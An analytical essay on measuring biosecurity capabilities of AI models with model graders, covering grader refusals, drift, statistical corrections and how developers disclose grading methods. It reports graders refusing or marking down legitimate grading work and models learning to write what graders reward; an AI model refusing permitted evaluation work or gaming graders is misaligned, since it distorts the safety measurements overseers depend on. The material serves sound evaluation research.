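The clearest published case of a grader refusing is in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Claude graded the model's answers on a general benchmark and refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The software averaged the other four, and the original results didn't show that two were missing. The data were correct, so the fix was to print the number of graded answers and count the refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety test for African languages, also reports that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable as graders.

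Neither project tested biology protocols, where refusals could distort scores more because a grader may be more likely to refuse a detailed, correct answer than a vague one that looks harmless. Suppose a grader refuses 20 of 100 answers, and that experts would give those 20 an average of 90 percent and the other 80 an average of 50 percent. The true average is 58 percent, but counting refusals as zero gives 40 percent and dropping them gives 50 percent. Both methods understate the tested model's capability, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

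A grader may also give a correct but hazardous answer a low mark because a good assistant would not have written it. This is harder to notice than a refusal because the output looks like any other grade. To check for it, compare the grader's signed bias on hazardous and harmless answers of similar quality. A grader that matches experts on *E. coli* but is much harsher on hazardous material is probably lowering scores because of the hazard. Refusals are simpler to handle. The software should record them as missing, never as zero, and report them for each question.

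A developer can avoid most refusals by grading with a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that it keeps for internal testing. This also keeps the text on the developer's own systems. However, such a grader usually comes from the same family as the model under test, so it may favor that model's answers. Comparing its grades with expert grades for answers from several model families would show whether it does.

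Outside evaluators usually don't have helpful-only models. They can ask a developer to switch off its filters. OpenAI did this when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, but that arrangement covered the model being tested, and a grader would need a separate one. Evaluators can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, or send every refused answer to a biologist, which works if refusals are rare. If the grader refuses a fifth of 960 answers, the biologist has to read 192.

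### When the tested model refuses

Evaluators have to record the tested model's refusals separately from its wrong answers and from the grader's refusals. A wrong answer is evidence that the model lacks some knowledge, but a model that refuses may still know the answer, and someone who bypasses its refusal training might obtain it.

The way refusals are scored can reverse a ranking. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent, but GPT-5.4's score excludes the roughly 16 percent of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as zero lowers its score to about 48 percent. GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9 percent of questions, so it would then rank higher whether or not its 53.2 percent already counts refusals as zero. Scoring only answered questions better measures capability, while counting refusals as zero better reflects what an ordinary user would get.

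Scoring a model only on the questions it answered can bias the result, because it may have refused the questions it would have done worst, or best, on. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of molecular biology methods such as bacterial transformation, but it had refused more than half of the questions. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models answered.

A response can include a refusal and still answer part of the question. In SecureBio's tests of AI agents, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not help and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. On one task, every run included a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. A grader that automatically gives refusals a zero would miss this content. It is better to record separately whether the model refused and how many rubric items the text meets.

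### Drift

An autograder's scores are comparable over time only if the grader stays the same. A company may retire the grader model, or the evaluator may replace it with a better one, and the new grader may be stricter or more generous. Suppose the old grader gave last year's model 50 percent and a new grader gives this year's model 58. To find out how much of the rise is real, the evaluator can have the new grader mark 100 of last year's answers again. If its marks are six points higher on average than the old grader's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is about three points. The real improvement is then between −1 and 5 points, before counting the uncertainty in the two models' own scores.

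The regraded answers should range from poor to excellent, in case the new grader is more generous only to answers of a certain quality. Regrading all the old answers is better and costs little, as long as the evaluator has kept them. An evaluator who uses an open-weight grader won't be forced to replace it, because nobody else can retire it.

Scores can also drift when the grader stays the same but the answers improve, because stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues saw this in programming, where stronger models' failures were more concentrated in the problems that graders found hardest. Roytburg and colleagues note that earlier research found that models that do well at a task also tend to be better at grading it. A grader that is less capable than the model it grades may therefore be least reliable on the answers that matter most.

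Such a change can look like progress. In the 200-protocol example, the autograder caught 85 percent of flawed protocols and reported a pass rate of 31 percent when the true rate was 20 percent. If a newer model is no better but makes subtler mistakes, and the autograder catches only 70 percent of its flawed protocols, the reported rate rises to 43 percent. Models trained against automatic graders may also learn to write what graders reward, which can raise their scores without improving their answers. Regrading old answers would reveal neither problem, because those answers haven't changed. Experts would have to grade the new model's answers to detect either one.

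## Using model-graded scores in a risk decision

A misleading rise in a model's reported pass rate matters most when a developer is deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, while older safety-critical industries estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert companies' thresholds into expected harm. They could make a rough estimate for cyberattacks but found the evidence in biology too thin to make one. People therefore have to judge what a pass rate on biology questions means for safety, and they need to know how wrong that rate could be.

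### What each error costs

A false pass makes the model look more capable than it is, so the developer may needlessly delay a release or block legitimate biology questions. A false fail can hide a real capability, so the developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. People weigh these errors differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this point about rules for choosing which companies to audit, since some people would rather accept needless audits and others missed dangers.

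A needless restriction does less harm if it is narrow. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether 52 models refuse dangerous biology questions, found that models can refuse more often in high-risk areas without refusing more often elsewhere in biology. Adding a well-targeted filter by mistake may therefore hinder researchers only a little, while withholding the whole model could hinder them a lot.

A standard rule from decision theory, which *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies to factory approvals, turns the two costs into a cut-off. If a needless restriction costs *r* and a missed capability costs *m*, the developer should restrict the model when the chance that it is over the threshold exceeds

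*r* / (*r* + *m*)

If missing the capability would do nine times as much harm as restricting a model unnecessarily, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being above the threshold, including some that are probably below it. Nobody can estimate these harms precisely, but the rule shows why a developer needs a range for the pass rate as well as a best estimate.

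### Trends, thresholds and human baselines

The autograder in the 200-protocol example passes 95 percent of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 85 percent of flawed ones (its specificity). With these error rates, a true rise of 10 points is reported as 8, which is good enough for tracking progress. But if the threshold is 50 percent, a model with a true rate of 45 percent is reported at 51 percent and appears to have crossed it.

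The same grader understates very strong models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the error changes direction at a true rate of

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

which is 75 percent here. A model with a true rate of 90 percent gets a reported 87.

High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculate in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader agreeing with experts on 90 percent of answers could, in the worst case, score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, reversing a true gap of almost 20 points. Real graders' errors are rarely that lopsided, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ranking of the top ten models changed a great deal, even though 79 percent of the key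 was correct.

Some thresholds compare the model with human experts, and using different graders for the two can also bias the result. Suppose the experts and the model both have a true pass rate of 40 percent. If biologists grade the experts' answers and the autograder grades the model's, the experts score 40 percent and the model scores 47. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the outputs they compare.

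Using the same grader for the experts and the model may not be enough, because people often write tersely and an autograder may miss correct steps in short answers. If its sensitivity is only 80 percent on the experts' answers, it reports a score of 41 percent for the experts and still 47 percent for the model. Biologists therefore need to check a sample of answers from both. The Network also asks for statistically robust baselines, which are hard to get from a few people. OpenAI's troubleshooting threshold, the 80th percentile of 12 biologists' scores, would depend mainly on the third-best score.

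### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards from the reported pass rate to the true one. Rearranging the earlier equation for the reported rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. If the grader has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, a reported pass rate of 60 percent becomes 0.45/0.80, or 56 percent. If the model makes subtler errors and the grader's specificity falls to 70 percent, the same reported rate becomes 0.30/0.65, or 46 percent. An evaluator who still used the old specificity would overstate the model's pass rate by 10 points.

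The corrected rate is uncertain because both the reported rate and the grader's error rates come from samples. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of error. If θ is the corrected rate, *p* the reported rate on *n* answers, *q₁* the sensitivity measured on *m₁* good answers and *q₀* the specificity measured on *m₀* flawed ones, the variance of θ is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*m₀* + θ² *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*m₁*] / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)²

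Suppose the autograder marks 960 answers and experts grade another 200 chosen at random. The corrected rate of 56 percent then has a margin of error of about 6 points. If specificity is 70 percent, the corrected rate is 46 percent, with a margin of about 9 points. Read loosely as a probability, this second estimate leaves about a 20 percent chance that the true rate is over a 50 percent threshold. The developer should restrict the model at that probability if it considers a missed capability nine times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, but not if it considers the two errors equally bad.

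A low reported pass rate can also mislead. Suppose a rubric recognises only one of several valid methods, so the autograder passes one in five workable answers and no flawed ones. If it reports a pass rate of 3 percent, the true rate is 15 percent. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model graders that look for failures in transaction agents, a reported rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. In a biosecurity test, a score near zero therefore provides little reassurance until experts have measured the grader's sensitivity, which requires some answers that they would pass.

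### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and also works for scores. Much as in Kim's method, the evaluator corrects the autograder's average score by its signed bias on the answers that experts have also graded:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *aᵢ* − (1/*n*) Σ (*aⱼ* − *eⱼ*)

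The first sum covers the *N* answers that only the autograder has marked. The second covers the *n* answers that have both an autograder score *a* and an expert score *e*. If *s_a* is the standard deviation of the autograder's scores and *s_d* that of the differences between autograder and expert, the 95 percent margin is

±1.96 × √(*s_d*²/*n* + *s_a*²/*N*)

Suppose the autograder gives 860 answers an average of 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Experts and the autograder both grade another 100 answers, and the autograder's scores are 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points in the differences. Subtracting the 5 points gives an estimate of 57 percent, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If the experts' scores also have a standard deviation of 25 points, their 100 grades alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, and they would have to grade about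 290 answers to match the combined result.

The method is valid even if the autograder is inaccurate, since a poor grader only makes the differences more variable and the margin wider. It assumes that the expert-graded answers are a random sample from the same pool as the rest, that nobody tuned the autograder on those answers, and that the experts' grades are correct.

If the autograder is bad enough, the combined estimate can be less precise than an estimate from the expert grades alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by giving the autograder a weight that depends on how well it predicts the experts' grades. A weight of one gives the original method, and a weight of zero uses only the expert grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the autograder is biased.

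### Reusing old expert grades

Prediction-powered inference and the sensitivity and specificity formula give different estimates when the experts graded an earlier model's answers. Suppose the earlier model had a true pass rate of 20 percent and a reported rate of 31 percent, and a new model's reported rate is 60 percent. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old bias of 11 points and gives 49 percent. The formula gives 56 percent, which is correct if the grader's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But if specificity has fallen to 70 percent, the true rate is 46 percent and both estimates are wrong.

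*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of grader error rates for different models can give badly wrong results. Model graders marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful. *PPI++*, using separate expert grades for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

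This is an extreme case. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of grader quality called Youden's *J*, so a low *J* magnifies every error. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, compared with 0.80 for the invented grader above. On mathematics questions, *J* was between 0.40 and 0.67 and did not clearly differ between the models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

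Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models. A report should also state whether the pass rate is raw or corrected, and which sources of uncertainty its interval covers.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, its sensitivity was 87.1 percent and its specificity was 96.8 percent. To calculate intervals for the corrected rates, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers and varied the grader's error rates. An evaluator of biology answers could similarly resample whole questions. The researchers acknowledge that their correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

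### What experts should read

Experts have to grade a random sample of answers to correct the overall score, and they should also read the answers that could change the decision. The evaluator should record the two sets separately, because hand-picked answers don't represent the rest and would bias the correction.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend a simple way to draw the random sample. The evaluator sorts answers into bands by autograder score, has experts grade the same share of each band, and weights the expert averages by band size. On datasets where people chose between chatbot answers, sampling without bands gave a mean squared error 7 to 62 percent higher than sampling with them. With ten bands, the best linear correction based on the autograder's scores reduced the error by only a further 1 to 5 percent. Fewer bands can work better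 when there are few expert grades. With 100 grades on one dataset, five bands per task group gave a smaller error than ten.

Auditing fewer of the answers that the autograder scores confidently can make the overall estimate less accurate. For one system that answered questions with citations, the top band had scores close to 1, but people judged only 77 percent of its answers to be supported. When a rule based on the autograder's apparent confidence cut the number of human checks in that band from 25 to 5, the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72 percent. In biology, the highest-scoring answers may include protocols that look complete but contain a mistake that would make them fail, so the random sample has to include enough of these answers.

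In addition to the random sample, experts should read high-scoring answers to the questions that matter most for the threshold, and answers on which repeated autograder runs disagree. Disagreement seems to be a useful sign of grading errors. The figures from Deng and colleagues imply that their grader was right on only about 52 percent of the extra answers that a stricter agreement rule sent to people. But many errors remained among the answers that were not sent to people, so experts still need to audit the random sample.

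The evaluator also has to decide when to repeat the validation.

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model under test | Experts grade a new random sample of its answers |
| The grader model or its settings | The new grader marks the stored expert-graded answers |
| The grader's instructions, after a review of its mistakes | The grader marks expert-graded answers that nobody used in the review |
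| The rubric | Experts regrade a sample with the new rubric, and the autograder marks the same answers |
| Nothing that the evaluator knows of | Experts grade a small random sample at regular intervals |

A new grader takes the least work to check because, as Fiedler notes, it can mark old expert-graded answers without new human grading. A new model under test takes the most work and is probably the most important change to check. Ellison and colleagues found that recent gains on biology benchmarks came mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. The new sample should therefore include enough of those tasks to show whether the grader can mark them.

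### Full automation, mixed grading and experts alone

The table compares the options for the model with a reported pass rate of 60 percent and a true rate of 56. The margins come from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In mixed grading, the autograder marks 960 answers, and both the autograder and experts grade another 200. One expert reads each answer in five minutes.

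| Method | Answers experts read | Expert hours | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 960 answers | 0 | 0 | 60 ± 3.1 |
| Mixed, sensitivity and specificity formula | 200 | 17 | 56 ± 6.3 |
| Mixed, prediction-powered inference | 200 | 17 | 56 ± 5.2 |
| Mixed, *PPI++* | 200 | 17 | 56 ± 4.6 |
| Experts only, 200 answers | 200 | 17 | 56 ± 6.9 |
| Experts only, 960 answers | 960 | 80 | 56 ± 3.1 |

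The margins assume independent answers, so they would be wider if the answers came from ten attempts at each of 96 questions. Full automation gives a range of 57 to 63 percent, which is as narrow as the range from 80 hours of expert grading but misses the true rate. Grading more answers this way would narrow the range around the same wrong value.

The sensitivity and specificity formula barely improves on the 200 expert grades alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 percent on both to improve on the expert grades, even with unlimited autograded answers. None of the seven graders they tested on people's votes between chatbot answers was good enough. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples, so it is usually better when experts have graded a fresh random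 sample.

With *PPI++*, the 200 expert grades in the example give about the same precision as 440 expert grades alone. The saving shrinks as models improve. If the true pass rate rose to 95 percent and the autograder kept the same error rates, 200 expert grades would be equivalent to at most about 320, however many answers the autograder marked. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the tested model, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert grades by more than half. In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

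*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that an outside firm gave the model 120 biology prompts and three specialists scored the responses blind. The 78 direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. The firm concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's critical threshold for biological threats. If each reading takes five minutes, three readings of 78 answers take about 20 hours of expert time, which is manageable before a major release but not for every checkpoint.

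Fully automated grading is reasonable for tracking a model during training, as long as nobody uses the score to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mixed grading suits most release decisions. Experts should read every answer when the question set is small, when the grader's *J* is low, or when the range from mixed grading includes the threshold and the decision depends on which side the model is on.

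An evaluator who keeps collecting expert grades until the confidence interval clears the threshold will sometimes stop because of chance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier human grades don't affect which items people grade next. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a first batch of human grades to choose the second and then pooled the two, their nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. It is safer to fix the size of a second batch in advance, or to have experts grade every remaining answer.

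## What developers disclose about their graders

Outsiders can judge a model's biology score only if they know how the company graded the answers, and their only source is usually the system card published with the model. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues observed that such reports often omitted basic details about methods. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks.

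### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria, three of which, 2(v-a) to 2(v-c), cover autograders. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the rest as well.

| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| 2(v-a) Grader model | The name of the base model | Also any fine-tuning or other modification |
| 2(v-b) Grading process | A brief description of the rubric, the instructions and how the grader judged answers | Also an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and how the developer combined repeated grades |
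| 2(v-c) Validation | Whether the developer compared the autograder with experts, with another autograder or with nothing, and the number and qualifications of any experts | Also an agreement statistic, and whether the comparison covered all the answers or a subset |

McCaslin and colleagues invented an example for each criterion. In the validation example, three microbiologists with doctorates independently grade a random sample of 192 of a model's 1,920 answers. The average Spearman correlation between their grades and the autograder's is about 0.8. If the 192 answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.85.

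Even this example leaves out a lot. An autograder that gave every answer two extra points would have the same correlation, so the correlation can't show whether the autograder scores too generously. If experts would fail 10 percent of the 192 answers, only about 19 would be flawed, too few to show how often the autograder misses a flaw. The example also lacks a measure of how closely the experts agreed with one another. STREAM requires that measure only when people do the grading, so a developer who uses an autograder can earn full marks without it.

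The example grading prompt shows why prompts are worth publishing, because a biologist who read it could find two problems that a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't reveal. The grader takes each step in the answer, finds the most similar step in a reference protocol, and awards a point if the two match in content and detail. An answer about bacterial transformation could therefore earn two points for one reference step by listing "thaw the cells on ice" and "keep the cells on ice until they thaw" separately. The prompt also has no instruction to deduct points for an extra step that ruins the experiment.

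STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer who did no validation can still earn the full point for 2(v-c) by briefly explaining why, while one who compared the autograder with an expert but published no figure earns half a point. Admitting that nobody checked the autograder is useful because readers then know to discount the model's score. But a high STREAM rating is no evidence that an autograder works, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests in it are badly flawed.

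Only information in the system card counts towards the rating, so a developer who validated an autograder in a research paper gets no credit unless the card repeats the result. The rule is strict but sensible for autograders, because the developer may have changed the grader model, the prompt or the questions after the paper came out.

### OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions

OpenAI has published a short statement about the autograder for its long-form biorisk questions, which cover five stages of creating a biological threat. It wrote the questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. In the August 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) identifies the autograder as the pre-mitigation, helpful-only version of o1-preview. OpenAI describes its check of the autograder as "validating agreement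 with a trusted biosecurity expert". It then adjusted the rubric and reworked the autograder based on the expert's feedback.

Against STREAM's criteria, this statement is strongest on the grader model, since it gives the name and version. It is weaker on the grading process, where OpenAI calls the rubrics detailed but gives no example prompt and doesn't state how many times the autograder marked each answer. On validation, it would probably earn half a point for naming one human expert.

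The statement includes no agreement figure or sample size. It also doesn't specify which models wrote the answers the expert checked, whether the expert graded them before seeing the autograder's marks, or whether any of the answers were held out.

OpenAI does not say whether it measured agreement on held-out answers, and this omission matters most because it changed the rubric after hearing from the expert. If it measured agreement on the same answers that prompted those changes, the result would be a poor guide to agreement on new ones. OpenAI's wording is equally consistent with reusing those answers, testing on new ones (which would be much stronger evidence), or running no second test.

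Relying on one expert adds another problem. If the expert's feedback shapes the rubric, the autograder's later agreement with that expert partly reflects the expert's own instructions.

An error in this autograder probably mattered less for gpt-oss than it would for a model close to a threshold. OpenAI assessed, among other things, whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The comparison included DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. If o1-preview graded a model from its own family too generously, it would have exaggerated any lead that gpt-oss had, so correcting the bias would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI's models could browse the web during the test and the other three could not, which is a larger problem for the comparison.

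OpenAI had its method of fine-tuning gpt-oss for misuse reviewed by SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models. The reviewers saw non-public details of the training data and evaluations, and had an hour to question the people who ran them. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added a test of protocol debugging, specified its expert baselines and improved its reporting of refusals. None of the changes summarised in the model card concerns the autograder.

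The long-form questions had also appeared in the April 2025 system card for o3, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as an example of automated grading. The contents page of OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 lists four biology tests. The long-form questions are not among them, so OpenAI's statement about their grader is gone too. OpenAI used the same four tests in 2026 to decide whether GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had reached its High threshold for biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices. Two of the four are multiple-choice. The other two, TroubleshootingBench and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, ask for short written answers about what went wrong in a laboratory protocol.

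### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because the three were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two analysts rated the reporting separately, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They sent their ratings to the companies for comment.

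STREAM has separate criteria for human and model graders, and for tests with and without a human baseline, so at most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to one test. At least one report met 16 of these 23 at least partly, and 8 fully. Individual tests met far fewer. For o3's long-form biorisk questions, OpenAI met 8 of 22 applicable criteria at least partly. The best result for any Claude test was 11 of 23, and for any Gemini test 5 of 19.

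The total of 22 for the long-form questions must include the grading criteria, because at most 20 criteria apply without them. For o3's open-ended ProtocolQA, which had a human baseline, Reed and colleagues counted 20 applicable criteria, of which OpenAI met 11. This suggests they did not rate how OpenAI graded ProtocolQA, even though someone or something had to mark the written answers. If so, raters can skip the grading criteria when a report never mentions a grader. A future version of STREAM could close this gap with an initial question about whether people, a model or a script marked the answers.

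Reed and colleagues also found a case in which the scoring method hid an improvement. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later used its preferred version, in which a model has to pick out every true statement, with a slightly different set of questions, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Neither test used an autograder, but a generous one could also hide progress by giving two models similar marks for answers of different quality.

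For some tests, readers could not tell how hard the grading was. Claude Opus 4's report covered 33 private questions on bioweapons knowledge. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed technical account. Checking a fact is much easier for an autograder than judging a plan. One example question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have made this clear, but none of the three reports gave an example for any test.

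These ratings cover three reports from one spring. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and they advised repeating the exercise on newer models.

### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's more recent reports give less information than the gpt-oss card about how written biology answers were graded. The biology sections of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) give the number of questions in ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where the questions came from and how many experts took each test, but they don't specify who or what marked the answers. The table compares these statements with STREAM's invented example and with a test of gender stereotypes in the GPT-5.6 card.

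| Report and test | Grader | Human check | Agreement figure | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM's invented example (2025) | A fine-tuned model | Three microbiologists with doctorates | Correlation of about 0.8 | 192 of 1,920 |
| gpt-oss card, long-form biorisk questions (August 2025) | o1-preview, pre-mitigation | One biosecurity expert | None | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 card, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |
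| GPT-5.6 card, gender stereotypes (July 2026) | GPT-4o | Ratings "consistent with human ratings" | None | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra card, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench (September 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |

The cards contain no evidence that the grading was careless. OpenAI may have validated an autograder for both tests, or had biologists mark every answer. But readers need to know which, because how they should interpret the results depends on it.

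OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 48.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra 48.4. Scores can level off that far below 100 percent only if something prevents models from earning credit on the remaining questions. Refusals account for about 15 points of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall. The rest could come from ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or a grader that rejects valid answers. The models may also not know the answers, in which case the test is not saturated. GPT-6 Astra answered about 57 of the 156 questions without earning credit. An expert who spent five minutes on each of those answers could find out in less than five hours how many deserved credit.

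Grader error could also have changed the result on ProtocolQA, the only one of the four tests on which GPT-6 Astra stayed below OpenAI's threshold for High capability. Even with refusals counted as correct, the model scored 45.4 percent (49 of 108 questions), and the threshold is 54 percent (59 questions). If the grader wrongly failed ten more answers than it wrongly passed, the true score would reach the threshold. That would not have changed OpenAI's decision, because it already treats the model as High based on the other three tests, but a similar error could change the decision for a model with mixed results.

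The threshold also depends on grading, since it comes from the scores of 19 scientists who took the same test. A fair comparison requires the same grader for the scientists' answers and the model's, but the cards don't specify whether one grader marked both. OpenAI's description of the threshold has also changed. In the gpt-oss card, 54 percent was the consensus baseline. For another test, OpenAI defines this baseline as the score from treating the experts' most common response to each question as their answer. In the 2026 cards, 54 percent is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. Both descriptions could be true by coincidence, but the cards don't explain the change.

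### Other tests with better disclosure

OpenAI discloses much more about automatic scoring elsewhere in the same cards. To offset the advantage of long answers on HealthBench, OpenAI publishes each model's raw score, its average answer length and a corrected score:

corrected score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.1 had a raw score of 64.2, the highest of the eight models in the table, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters. Correcting for length lowers its score by 13.3 points to 50.9, the lowest of the eight. OpenAI gives no such correction for the written biology tests. Short answers may not need one, but length could affect scores on protocols of several pages as much as it does on health advice.

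The GPT-6 Astra card also describes a faulty grader in cybersecurity. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, OpenAI found that the public grader did not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw. OpenAI added a second AI agent to examine each attempt and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. A similar note about a biology grader would show readers what kind of mistake OpenAI found and how it responded, without revealing anything dangerous.

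OpenAI retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences to bind certain proteins, and other models, mostly from a family called BPNet, predicted how well each sequence would bind. OpenAI decided that the test couldn't show whether the sequences would bind in reality, and that a better score might eventually mean only that a model had learned to imitate BPNet's mistakes. Both concerns also apply to autograders that mark protocols without anyone running them.

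Several of the replacement tests avoid the problem by comparing predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements. In one, the model predicts how single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect its activity, and a program compares the predictions with measurements the model has not seen, so no language model has to judge the answer. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction, at least for assessing whether models can replace expert researchers. In a review of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR identified an RNA design task from May 2026 as the newest automated test for that purpose, and a program can presumably score it.

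These tests still require judgement. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of EUREKA-Bench, in which a model invents new methods for computational biology. OpenAI scores a method's predictions against held-out results but grades its novelty separately. Novelty can't be checked against a laboratory measurement, so an evaluator would want to know who or what graded it and how closely qualified people agreed. The quoted passage doesn't include this information. Novelty may also be harder to grade than a protocol, because a grader has to know what others have already tried.

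### SecureBio and other outside evaluators

An outside evaluator that writes its own questions usually knows more about the grading than the developer does. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such evaluators fill in the parts of STREAM they know best, including how they built the test. By that reasoning, SecureBio should name the grader for World Class Bio, which it left out of its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5. Two of its staff helped write STREAM, so it is well placed to report this.

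SecureBio is more informative in other ways. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists scores from experts with doctorates beside the model's, and SecureBio's own scientists tested a helpful-only version by hand. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio published both a summary and a full technical report with its methods and limitations. OpenAI's system cards describe SecureBio's work only briefly, and the descriptions in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards give World Class Bio scores without naming a grader. Under STREAM's single-document rule, those cards would get no credit for details that SecureBio published elsewhere.

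Reported scores are hard to compare without these details. In the July card for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 scores 59.7 percent on World Class Bio, but SecureBio reported 53.2 percent in April for a pre-release version. SecureBio may have tested a later version of the model, treated refusals differently, or changed the questions or the grader. The 6.5-point difference is slightly larger than the 6-point gap in the GPT-6 Astra card, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 61.6. A reader who doesn't know why GPT-5.5's score changed can't be confident that the gap between the other two models reflects ability. Version numbers for the grader and the question set beside each score would show whether either had changed.

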